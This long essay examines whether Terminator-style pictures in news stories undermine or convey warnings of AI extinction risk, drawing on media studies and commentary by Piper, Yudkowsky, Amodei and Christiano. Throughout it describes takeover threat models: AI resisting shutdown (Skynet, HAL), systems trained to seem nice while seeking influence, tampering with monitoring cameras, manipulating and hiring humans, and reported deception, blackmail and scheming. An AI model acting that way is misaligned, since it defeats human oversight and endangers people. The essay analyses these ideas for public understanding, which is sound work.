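# Do Science-Fiction Pictures Trivialize or Convey Warnings of AI Catastrophe?

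## The pictures, the films and the warnings

Some researchers and technology executives warn that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or end human control of the future. These warnings are catastrophic AI risk claims, and the strongest, the extinction warning, is that AI could kill everyone. News outlets often print these claims beside science-fiction visuals, meaning film stills, stock pictures and illustrations that borrow from fiction about hostile machines, above all from *The Terminator* (1984). Observers disagree about the effect. Some say the pictures trivialize the warnings, in that readers take a claim less seriously than if they had seen the text alone. Sceptics of the danger complain that the pictures make it look real. Others think a famous film can convey the claim, in that it helps readers notice, understand or remember it.

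*Experts claim AI will trick humans into creating 'superintelligent' robot army* (Moorhouse, 2025), which the British site LADbible ran on 25 September 2025, is a fair example. It reports a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies AI risk. Yudkowsky warned that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Moorhouse added that the two men put the chance of AI enslaving or wiping out humanity between 95 and 99.5 per cent. None of the sentences quoted from them mentions a robot, but one picture, credited to Paramount Pictures, has the caption "The robot army is coming folks". The caption under a Getty stock picture concedes that humans would probably lose a fight against superintelligent robots, and the story ends with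 a joke about the plot of *The Terminator* in reverse.

Newspapers had made the same substitution in 2023. The Daily Star (2023), a British tabloid, reported the physicist Max Tegmark's fear that "AI robots" with superintelligence could hasten the end of humanity, but it quoted him only on artificial intelligence, which he described as "relentlessly overtaking humans on task after task". Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told British MPs that "superhuman AI" could kill everyone. The first sentence of the agency story, which the Jamaica Gleaner ran as *Robots could drive humanity to extinction* (2023), compared his scenario to the 1984 film.

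### What the warnings claim

The claim is older than these headlines. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who spent his career on machines modelled on the brain, told the American broadcaster PBS in 2023 that humanity was possibly "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". Agence France-Presse quoted both men in a report that Space Daily carried. Company heads joined in too. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) records that *The Independent* quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in its 2023 article "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn".

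In 2026 the warnings still come from academic researchers, non-profits set up to study the danger, and people who run the companies building the most capable systems. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* traces much of the organised advocacy to the rationalists, who gathered around the web forum LessWrong, and to the overlapping effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct charity by calculating where it does most good.

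The usual mechanism in these warnings is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI with the goal of making diamonds that kills everyone because human bodies contain atoms it can use. The AI's motive is instrumental, since it kills people to achieve another goal and not out of hatred. Freethink's critic retells the scenario and calls such stories "riddled with holes".

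The AI also does not need a body to begin with. A software agent is an AI program that pursues a goal by acting through computers and networks, such as by running code, logging into accounts or sending messages. In July 2026, software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An embodied threat is a danger from a machine with a physical body, such as a robot or an armed drone.

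Newspapers seldom explain any of this. Horváthová gathered 196 articles from 33 British newspapers that mentioned AI as an existential risk in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most did so in passing. In the five she analysed closely, the writers tended to quote somebody influential on the danger and then move on to another topic. Five articles are few, and Horváthová openly opposes talk of distant apocalypses. But if her reading holds more widely, many readers have little except the picture and the film reference to help them work out how the deaths would happen.

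### The recurring pictures

Killer-robot imagery is science-fiction imagery of an armed or menacing robot, usually humanoid, modelled on the machine that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *The Terminator*. Some pictures show a whole humanoid with a gun, and others show only the red-eyed metal skull that the film reveals when the cyborg loses its skin. The AI Myths website, which catalogues misconceptions about AI, refers to "ubiquitous Terminator images" in *AI equals shiny humanoid robots*. Agence France-Presse's report *Will AI really destroy humanity* (The Jakarta Post, 2023) called the red-eyed cyborg "a seductive image, particularly for the media".

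A quieter picture is that of HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The audience sees HAL mainly as a camera lens with a red glow. A picture of that lens is therefore a science-fiction image with no robot in it, and it is closer to a software agent than the skull is.

These hostile images belong to a larger and mostly harmless stock of AI pictures. *Better Images of AI* (Dihal and Duarte, 2023) draws on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, research and the arts. It lists androids with guns and borrowings from *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Minority Report*, but also glowing brains, the colour blue, white robots, the falling green code of the *Matrix* films and Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* with a robot's hand. AI Myths adds robots typing on keyboards and robots wearing headphones.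 The dispute over AI warnings concerns the menacing images.

Robots appear in a small minority of press pictures about AI, at least in Germany, according to the best count available, though critics of this imagery often write as if they illustrated nearly every AI story. For *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues coded 818 images from AI articles in six German quality newspapers and magazines. Robots made up 16 per cent of the objects in the pictures in 2019 and 7 per cent in the year after ChatGPT's release. People, usually the protagonists of the story, made up 44 and 45 per cent. In the later year there were 67 robots across 668 images, so at most about one picture in ten showed a robot, though 97 per cent of those robots were humanoid.

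That count leaves out tabloids and pools extinction warnings with every other kind of AI story. It also conflicts with an earlier automated analysis by Zhai and colleagues, reviewed by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, which found that robots were the most common type of image in news articles from the website AI Topics and that their share rose between 2015 and 2019. Stories about danger may well be illustrated differently from the average AI story. In *Robots and Code*, a study of how German quality media illustrated the risks of AI in 2024, Krause (2024) writes that robots, androids and code turn up particularly where journalists describe possible dangers to society and humanity. So the low German figure, though good evidence about AI news in general, is weak evidence about stories that warn of catastrophe.

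The vocabulary, at least, has lasted. In February 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story that presented AI as a potential "killing machine". HIIG, a Berlin research institute, replied with *Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), which has an image of a volcanic eruption at the top of the page.

### Skynet and the cyborg

*The Terminator* and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) tell one continuous story. The American military hands its defences to Skynet, a computer network, which starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Survivors fight back, and Skynet sends an android back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born. The resistance sends a soldier to protect her. In the second film, a more advanced android hunts the leader as a boy, while a reprogrammed android of the older type guards him. The boy and his mother try to prevent Skynet's creation.

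In the Terminator films, Skynet is software and the robots are its tools, but the robots take up nearly all the screen time. Matthew Yglesias points out in his 2022 Slow Boring article *The case for Terminator analogies* that people who saw the films once, long ago, remember Schwarzenegger getting into fights, while Skynet launches its missiles offscreen.

The Terminator films give two accounts of why Skynet attacks humanity. In the first, a soldier from the future explains that the network "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". The second is more sympathetic to the machine. Skynet learns so fast that its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fires at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. This motive is instrumental, since Skynet cannot pursue any goal once it has been shut down. Yglesias considers the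 story a decent popular treatment of misalignment. He recommends using it to explain an unfamiliar claim to an audience that already knows the films, provided the speaker sets aside the androids with shotguns.

No one can follow that advice with a still photograph, because a network has no face, so anyone who wants a frame from these films for a news story will end up with the cyborg. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, credits the series with almost 40 years of influence on public ideas of AI gone astray, and describes the original film as being about "a humanoid killing machine" that a hostile network sends back in time.

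### How a picture gets onto a story

According to Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, journalists very seldom help choose the pictures for their articles. She told the journalist Marina Adami, in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots*, that visual communication is "quite a separate department in newsrooms". Most outlets rely on stock photo libraries, which hold little under "AI" besides blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. Mustaklem finds the pictures of 10 to 25 years ago much like today's. Adami admitted that she had used such images herself, writing that software is hard to photograph and a robot looks like "a safe option".

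People who commission pictures have the same difficulty. At one of Dihal and Duarte's roundtables, a designer from a national media company asked how to represent technologies that have no physical device. Meanwhile, demand has grown. The picture agency Getty Images reports on its undated page *AI* that customers' searches for "Artificial Intelligence" rose 179 per cent over twelve months.

Picture desks are also short of time. In *Getty Images launches a new AI tool*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk about the agency's picture-suggesting software, Hamilton said that publishers must put out more content, faster, and with "more engaging imagery", because they are competing for attention. The article also reports that the software's judgement comes partly from its developers' analysis of published articles and the images that ran with them. A picture desk that follows the software's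 suggestions will therefore tend to repeat past choices.

Image generators repeat the same clichés. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, from AI as Normal Technology, tested Stable Diffusion, an early text-to-image program, with a set of prompts about AI, and more than 90 per cent of the results repeated the clichés of the stock libraries. When Adami asked ChatGPT for an image of recent developments in AI, she got a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. *Covering the News with (AI) Style* (2020) describes how *The New York Times* drew on its older AI imagery to make AI-generated art for a special section on AI. Engineers trained one network on web images to recognise what "AI" looks like, then used it to rank pictures from the newspaper's earlier AI articles. A person chose one of the top results, a human and a robot shaking hands, and a second network drew new hands.

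It is harder to establish how much of this is a deliberate attempt to get clicks. An essay on AIhub attributes the survival of the stock pictures more to "mindless inertia" than to intention, though it allows that some editors want a sensational image to raise engagement. Frightening AI stories do well. Steve Rose of *The Guardian*, whom Freethink's critic quotes, wrote in 2023 that his piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion. Ian Hogarth's essay against a race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website on the day it appeared. These results reflect the subject, headline and picture together, so they don't isolate the picture's effect. None of these accounts comes from a tabloid picture desk, so a click-seeking motive there remains a plausible guess.

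### Match, belief and attention

Arguments about these pictures tend to mix up three questions: whether the picture matches the claim, whether it changes readers' belief in the claim, and whether it gets them to look at the claim at all.

Anyone can judge whether a picture matches its article by comparing the two, without surveying readers. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues did this for their German sample and found few glaring mismatches. Only 8 per cent of the articles on generative AI in 2022/23 had a robot picture, and robots appeared most often with articles on reinforcement learning, a training method common in robotics. The match is harder to judge for extinction warnings, because they concern systems that do not exist yet and the text often omits how the harm would happen. A critic who thinks the Terminator is a bad match has to say what the danger would look like instead.

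Critics who take the risk seriously expect a picture of a killer robot to lower belief in the warning, while sceptics expect it to raise belief. These two main camps cannot both be right about the average effect of a given picture on a given audience, though the same picture could put off some readers and frighten others. Testing their predictions takes something like a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different wording, question order or pictures and compare their answers.

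A picture could draw more readers to a warning while making it less convincing. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which images hold readers' attention better than text and are easier to remember. If a Terminator picture doubled the number of people who opened an article but halved the share who were convinced by it, the article would convince as many readers as it would with a dull picture. A campaigner, a sceptic and a picture editor would each describe that result differently.

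## The case that the pictures make warnings look like fantasy

The belief that a Terminator picture makes a warning less convincing rests on the reader's association of the picture with fiction. A reader sees the red-eyed skull before reading the story and recognises the film. The reader enjoys such films without believing them, so "AI could kill everyone" seems like a film plot that somebody has taken literally. The reader then discounts the person along with the claim, because an adult who mistakes an action film for a forecast is probably a poor judge of other things too.

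Any step in this chain can fail. Some readers will treat the skull as decoration, the way they treat a photo of coins above a story about inflation. Others will think of the film, read on, and find the argument better than they expected. So the case holds only if many readers go from seeing the picture to thinking of the film to dismissing the warning as fantasy, and only if the picture is the cause, since the words of the warning might have reminded them of the film anyway.

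### Piper, Yudkowsky and Amodei

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, made this case plainly in March 2021 on The Weeds, a policy podcast. Her interviewer, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2*, said he loved the film and asked whether the danger was "for real". According to the transcript by skluug, a pseudonymous blogger, Piper replied that AI risk doesn't look much like the Terminator films, and that "all this crazy sci-fi" had "sort of damaged" work on the risk. She loosely summarized the plot as robots coming to loathe humanity and arriving with guns, with only one time traveller standing in their way. She said people who have that in mind when they think about AI will of course find the subject ridiculous.

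Piper was talking about the films and had just heard a sound clip, so her complaint applies to news pictures only if a still reminds people of the same silly plot. It probably does for anyone who has seen the film. Yglesias later wrote in Slow Boring that her reaction to the analogy was "very negative", and that other very clever people he knew who worried about AI also seemed to dislike it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained about the pictures themselves three years earlier, in a conversation with the author and podcaster Sam Harris. Yudkowsky's institute published the transcript as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI"* (2018). He laughed as he said that people on all sides were "annoyed with the journalists who insist on putting a picture of the Terminator" on every article about the subject. But his reason differs from Piper's. He said that nobody on his side of the argument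 thinks computers will spontaneously start wanting to hurt people. He was objecting to the motive the film supposedly gives the AI, and a reader could get that motive wrong while believing every word of an article.

Harris raised the issue of credibility in that exchange. He called the armies of malicious robots a "cartoon fear" and a straw man that he and Yudkowsky often met. In his account, opponents bring up the film, which they find easier to rebut than the actual argument. A newspaper that prints the skull beside the argument makes it even easier for them to do this.

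In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a complaint similar to Piper's. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the least sensible voices rose to the top during the worries about AI in 2023 and 2024, and that they used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He thought a backlash was inevitable and that the issue would become culturally polarised. By 2025 and 2026, he wrote, AI opportunity, not AI risk, was driving many political decisions.

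Amodei takes the danger seriously and is making a causal claim about credibility, but the claim concerns how people talk, not which pictures editors choose. He also blames two other faults, the demand for extreme action and the lack of evidence to justify it, and either could have caused a backlash without the science-fiction language. The blogger thezvi, who shares the general worry, rejected the diagnosis in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He read the passage as an attempt to occupy a sensible-looking middle ground, and he considered "doomerism", Amodei's name for the quasi-religious style, a slur.

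Amodei still uses science fiction himself. He opens the essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, and he titles the section on AI systems that slip out of human control "I'm sorry, Dave", a line spoken by HAL 9000. Readers of a long essay on AI policy will take the heading as an in-joke, but it also gives a picture editor an obvious illustration, HAL's red lens.

Other people who warned of extinction in 2026 explained the disbelief without mentioning films. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, acknowledged in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people often don't believe the claim. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought its work too dangerous, wrote on X that he needed to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he added,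 in a post that Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* quotes. His difficulty suggests that a picture could do most damage when readers have no specific scenario in mind. Newspapers seldom supply one, and the skull brings to mind a ready-made one that involves time travel.

### "Science fiction" as a put-down

People do use the association with science fiction as a reason not to listen to warnings about AI. The AI researcher David Krueger gave an early account of this in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, a 2023 essay for *New Scientist*. When worries about extinction resurfaced outside the field, Krueger wrote, researchers were "too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant and their worries as science fiction". He knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, and had at first assumed that his colleagues had good reasons for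 not worrying. After ten years in the field, he had concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical, and that AI researchers often didn't know the arguments.

The most prominent user of the label in 2026 was Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the chipmaker that supplies the big AI companies. In January he complained, as Windows Central reported, that well-respected people had painted a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". In July, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he gave an interview to warn policymakers off such stories, calling the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and the imagined future behind it "science fiction". None of the remarks that Axios printed identifies a false step in the argument for the danger. He uses the label there in place of a rebuttal, which is what Harris had complained of. Huang also has a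 commercial interest in quick adoption and light rules, so his words are better evidence of what he expects to work on politicians than of how films have affected his own beliefs.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade is harder to dismiss as biased by the same interests. He works on security at the firm SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments are unsound, that they are "sci-fi" and "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking", and that they help the laboratories to recruit.

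Columnists cite particular films when they discuss the warnings. Thomas Claburn of the technology site The Register found the 2026 warnings "unpersuasive" and said that a "Skynet scenario" would "require monumental human stupidity", according to The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*. This is an argument about human behaviour, with Skynet as shorthand for the outcome he doubts. He dismisses the extinction warning but still worries about AI, and wants laws that jail executives when their models do harm. In Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026), a columnist suggested that a person's position may depend on how deeply they internalised *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. That remark addresses the believers' psychology but not their reasons.

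Yudkowsky's own book received the treatment he had complained of. The website Mind Matters reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Soares, under the headline *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious* (2025). Above the headline is a stock picture captioned "Cybersecurity big data, robots ai innovation idea". A reader who sees only the top of the page would think that Yudkowsky and Soares are afraid of a film character.

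Politicians supply fewer examples. The Salon column reports that Donald Trump called the AI apocalypse a "hoax", which implies that people warning of it are lying, whereas "science fiction" implies that they are fantasising. On All-In, the podcast that David Sacks co-hosted while he was the White House's AI adviser, the presenters attacked people who worry about AI killing everyone but repeatedly agreed that existential risk from AI is real. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* reports this concession, although its reviewer was hostile and had every reason to leave it out. So people who give a warning can lose standing with an audience that still accepts the warning.

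### Disbelief without a picture

These examples show that "science fiction" is a common insult, but not that any picture caused the disbelief behind it. Huang was responding to other chief executives, and Claburn to what Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger had said, chiefly on X. A claim that machines could exterminate humanity resembles *The Terminator* with or without a picture of the skull, so people who already think the claim absurd can easily dismiss it by comparing it to the film.

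Krueger's essay contains a good example of disbelief in a plainly stated warning. At a White House press conference in 2023, a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI, and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, couldn't suppress her laughter. The question, as Krueger quotes it, mentions no robots or films.

The same bare warning got a different reception three years later. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told Victoria Derbyshire that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent within a decade was "not unreasonable", and she replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball recounts the exchange in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He regrets that she had no better answer, and blames an AI industry that has exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines. On that view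 the stories make audiences too ready to believe, the reverse of Piper's complaint. Two broadcasts are weak evidence, and a Nobel laureate in the studio commands more respect than a second-hand question in a briefing room. Still, the Terminator films were equally famous on both occasions, so something other than the films must explain the difference between laughter and alarm.

Yudkowsky suggested to Harris that researchers disbelieve the warnings because of their experience with weak AI, and only then compare them to films. He imagined a researcher who has spent a month trying, without quite succeeding, to get an AI to draw the digits from zero to nine. Told that an AI might deceive people, this researcher asks who would go to all the trouble of making it good at deception, decides that nobody sane would, and concludes, "This is a Hollywood plot." Yudkowsky invented the speech, so it is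 evidence only of how he saw his opponents, but it fits Krueger's history. Krueger wrote that by 2012 several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded.

That reason for disbelief is less convincing now. Amodei lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviours that developers have seen in AI systems, though nobody set out to teach them. If the label had depended only on the machines' weakness, it should have fallen out of use, but Huang and Guerrero-Saade were still using it in 2026. Perhaps the association with films by itself keeps people using the label, as Piper would expect, or perhaps they have found other reasons to disbelieve and kept it.

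People also have reasons unrelated to films to doubt the warnings. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (September 2026), a columnist remembers hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then hearing about nuclear winter, then about a climate catastrophe whose date kept moving. Someone who has lived through several such predictions can doubt the next one without any influence from films. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they take on the nature of religious arguments. A *Washington Post* editorial, as summarised by The Week, objected that the people who build AI have no special knowledge of machines that do not yet exist. Others question the motives behind the warnings. Michael Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still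 a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction also advertises AI as extraordinarily powerful, and Huang told Axios that some companies hoped for regulations to their advantage.

All of these doubters would keep their doubts if every newspaper replaced the skull with a photograph of a data centre. But they are an unusual sample, because people who write columns and run institutes have usually made up their minds, and an illustration is unlikely to change them. Piper's complaint is about people who are meeting the subject for the first time and have given it no thought. Pictures could affect those people a good deal without any sign of it in the public debate, and only experiments that vary the picture and hold the text fixed can show whether they do.

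The American Conservative's columnist asked a chatbot how AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and it gave him "a few scarily plausible ideas". He illustrates the instrumental motive by comparing humanity to an ant hill on a building site. He remained unconvinced but said that his scepticism was changing. His shift hints that doubters are moved by hearing a mechanism, which Coxon finds so hard to convey.

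### A reply: the plot is silly because of the claim

In 2022 skluug began a reply to everyone who denies that AI risk is like *The Terminator* with Piper's answer on The Weeds. The blogger suspects that most denials have little to do with anything particular to the film. On this account, people think the film's plot is silly, and advocates, who do not want people to think AI risk is silly, announce that it is not like *The Terminator*. The blogger would accept this if it applied only to trimmings such as Schwarzenegger's one-liners, but objects that critics of the comparison extend it to the film's underlying story of an AI that turns on humanity.

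One objection is that this reasoning is dishonest, because people arguing in good faith should consider whether a message is true before they consider how an audience will take it. If the danger does resemble the film, they should say so even when it is inconvenient. The blogger accuses people of letting their wish to sound respectable shape what they believe about the resemblance, not of deliberate deceit.

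The other objection is practical. People think the film silly in large part because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and the speaker is about to claim that this could happen. Denying the likeness therefore doesn't reduce their disbelief. It may also add suspicion, because listeners who hear "it's not like *Terminator*" and then a description that sounds exactly like it will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is dodging. Any claim that an unfamiliar danger matters enormously will meet disbelief, and a speaker who plays down the danger to avoid this also weakens the claim. The blogger advises admitting with good humour that the claim sounds crazy and then sticking to it. The answer the blogger thinks Piper should have given begins "Yes. That is for real" and goes on to exclude "the time travel stuff". This reply doesn't depend on the further claim that the film helps by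 giving people a way into the subject.

Jean-Pierre's laughter supports the blogger, since she laughed at the premise with no film attached. But the blogger's reply is advice to a speaker, who can set aside the time travel in half a sentence, which a still of the cyborg doesn't allow. The blogger concedes that the time-travelling assassin is a key part of why serious people scorn the film. Yglesias, who endorses the blogger's position, wrote in Slow Boring that a listener who takes him to be warning of an android in a leather jacket with a shotgun will "understandably think I'm an idiot". So two of the comparison's best-known defenders accept that the cyborg can discredit the speaker, and the case against the pictures depends on that premise.

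The blogger's phrase "in large part" is a guess about how much of the film's silliness comes from extermination and how much from the cyborg. Somebody could test it by showing readers an extinction warning with a picture of the skull, a picture of a server room or no picture. Readers will doubt the warning about equally in all three cases if the premise makes it seem silly, but if the cyborg does, they will doubt it less when the skull is absent. Piper's summary doesn't settle the matter, because she lumped the loathing, the guns and the time traveller together with the extermination and called it all ridiculous.

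The charge of dishonesty applies only to people who privately see the likeness and deny it for effect. Piper and Yudkowsky gave a substantive reason for denying it, that the films' robots hate humanity and a real AI would not. If they sincerely believed this, they were not being evasive, even if they were wrong about the films. The charge also does not apply to speakers who neither claim nor deny the likeness.

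Speakers who keep quiet about the film can't make a picture desk do the same, as LADbible's treatment of Yudkowsky and Soares showed.

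## The case that the pictures show the wrong danger

A reader could believe an extinction warning completely and still expect the wrong danger, according to *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark helped to found in 2014. Its example is the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", and it adds that such stories typically come with a picture of an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. It says these stories sum up the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about, and that they combine as many as three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

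A machine can be dangerous without being conscious. The institute gives the example of a driverless car, whose experiences, if it has any, make no difference to a pedestrian it hits. A machine can also have a goal without having experiences. A heat-seeking missile has one in the narrow sense that the simplest way to explain its path is to say that it is trying to hit something. Some readers assume that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious, and the Terminator films encourage this mistake, since Skynet attacks just after it becomes "self-aware". A reader who believes this may worry less on hearing that chatbots feel nothing.

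The institute also considers evil a distraction, writing that "the real worry isn't malevolence, but competence." It gives the example of another anthill, which is in the way of a hydroelectric dam whose builders have nothing against ants. The institute sympathises with robotics pioneers such as Rodney Brooks who feel demonised by tabloids that decorate articles with "metal monsters with red shiny eyes". Its own concern is intelligence with misaligned goals, whatever machine it runs on.

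A still picture conveys some of these errors more readily than others. It shows a robot, and it can suggest malice with a scowl or a red eye, but it can hardly show that the machine is conscious. Readers get that idea from the films or the text. If an editor replaced the skull with a server room, the robot and the scowl would be gone, but readers might still expect the machine to become conscious.

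### Harm without a body

The institute argues that a misaligned superhuman AI needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to cause trouble. It could make money by outsmarting the financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders, and develop weapons that people cannot understand. Even if nobody could ever build a robot, the institute says, the AI could pay people or trick them into building or delivering what it needed, without their knowing what they were helping.

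These methods would reinforce one another. An agent that had made money by trading could set up a company and hire a laboratory technician who believed that the orders came from a human manager. The institute doesn't work out any such sequence, and it assumes an AI that is better than people at every step. Banks check their customers and laboratories can refuse strange orders, so a weaker system would probably get caught. But the list supports the narrower point that the lack of a body would not by itself stop an AI with those abilities, just as it did not stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

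ChaosGPT gives a crude idea of what a chatbot might try if asked to plot against humanity, though it is not evidence that the plot would succeed. An anonymous programmer gave it the goal of destroying humanity, and according to VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong*, it chose manipulating people through sites such as Twitter over a fiery apocalypse. Twitter suspended its account, and VICE considered the project more of a stunt than a serious attempt.

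A picture of a rebellious robot, such as a frame from *The Terminator*, also leaves out human culprits. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) sorts the ways AI could lead to very bad outcomes into overlapping families. It begins with catastrophic misuse, in which people use AI to cause a national or global disaster, for example through cyberattacks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all consider such events in their safety policies. In these cases the AI may do exactly what its user wants instead of rebelling.

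People's expectations also affect the precautions they ask for. Someone who imagines metal soldiers has reason to want guns kept away from robots, and can take comfort from how clumsy most robots are. A BBC reporter offered that comfort in an article about a new Terminator film, writing that AI systems could play Go and recognise faces but were "a long way off being able to control a body". Yglesias, who quotes the article in Slow Boring, calls the point about bodies a red herring. Skynet does its damage by launching missiles, which a computer can obviously do. The reporter made the mistake that the critics predict, though it may have come from the film itself.

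Someone who expects the danger to come from a software agent would ask which networks and accounts it can reach, who checks its payments and orders, how its developers tested its goals, and whether anyone could still stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, objects that people who propose switching such a system off talk as if superintelligent machines were "too stupid to think of that possibility". *Terminator 2* fits his objection, because the attempt to pull the plug starts the war.

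But the same film suggests a bad precaution. Its heroine, Sarah Connor, tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that led to Skynet. Yglesias points out that sabotage could harm a military project but would not end the research, because the American armed forces are well funded and compete with those of Russia and China. He likes the third film for showing that she had only delayed Skynet. He thinks somebody has to solve the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence, which is hard to film.

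Pictures of soldiers also suggest a war that people might win. skluug concedes that the films show a broadly fair fight, in which the machines never do anything particularly clever, and explains that there would be no film if humans stood no chance. The blogger writes that anyone who objects to this should describe the real risk as "worse than Terminator".

### The Vox article and what "influence" meant

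Dylan Matthews rejected the comparison in a Vox article headed "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." He relied on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In the LessWrong post *What failure looks like*, paulfchristiano (2019) described a stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought failure would probably not look like this, and told a two-part story instead.

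Part of *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe without any attack, summed up as "going out with a whimper". Machine learning is better at goals that people can measure quickly. It can more easily reduce reported crimes than prevent crime, and more easily persuade voters than help them work out which candidate would bring about the society they want. In this scenario, as companies and governments hand more decisions to such systems, the measurable targets drift away from what people wanted. The police hide their failures and suppress complaints because that improves the numbers. People get richer for a while, the educated argue about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control.

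The other part describes a sudden catastrophe. Developers train an AI system by searching through a vast number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes would also score well, since doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour can then favour the systems that are best at seeming nice. These systems remain useful until people depend on automation too heavily to recover from a widespread failure. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems stop behaving as intended, and the disruption spreads and leads others to do the same. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence.

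People could not simply reverse either outcome. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the situation to delegating all the work to 100 billion employees. He said the resulting system would be much more powerful than humans and could clearly stop anyone who tried to undo the change.

Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion. His examples were a start-up founder who must win over investors and machines that go on advising people after society has broken down. In the comments on LessWrong, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Christiano's phrasing misled readers into thinking that his scenarios had no robot armies seizing control of the world. Shulman argued that by that stage every army worth anything would be robotic. Christiano agreed that Matthews's Vox article had made a mistake. He had counted "controls the military" as a central example of influence, and he accepted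 that the word had probably given people the wrong idea. He added that the violent part of his story "really is more like Terminator".

In his original post, he had already mentioned military leaders who give an order and find that nobody obeys it, and had conceded that his expectations would look more like the stereotype if AI progressed fast enough. skluug also pointed out that Matthews had wrongly described Skynet as something people built on purpose to slaughter other people. In a comment beneath skluug's post, someone who appears to be Matthews welcomed the correction and admitted that he had not seen *The Terminator* in a while. Matthews's article was meant to replace the film with a more accurate forecast, but it got both the film and the forecast partly wrong.

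Christiano still didn't want robots to be the centre of the story. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, he wrote, "the ship is so sailed", and he wanted people to focus on the earlier period when they could still change course. He also thought the image made the technical problem look too easy. People who picture killing ask how to give an AI a goal that stops it from killing. He expected developers to manage that, for instance by training systems to choose actions that people would rate as acceptable on video, but humans could lose control even if every video looked fine.

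Shulman replied that an AI might tamper with the cameras, as Christiano had written elsewhere. He also thought that people understand the danger better if they are told plainly that it ends with AI in control of armed force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year. Their remaining disagreement was largely about emphasis. If they are right, a picture of killer robots shows a possible late stage of the catastrophe but omits the earlier stages, when readers could do something.

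A more accurate picture could mislead in a similar way. Wei Dai, another commenter, worried that any vivid story of a single AI risk could stick in readers' minds and lead them to think it is the main or only one. He listed several other risks that Christiano's story didn't cover, and he still considered the stereotyped catastrophe quite plausible.

### What Skynet wants

The scripts don't support the complaint that the Terminator films are about machines that hate people. The blogger skluug points out that no character in the first two films explains Skynet's attack by hatred. On skluug's reading, Skynet attacks to preserve itself in both films ("Skynet fights back" is the line in the second), and Schwarzenegger plays the cyborg without emotion. skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which an AI compares humanity to a plague. HAL 9000 doesn't kill out of hatred either,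 but because it believes the crew will endanger the mission by shutting it down.

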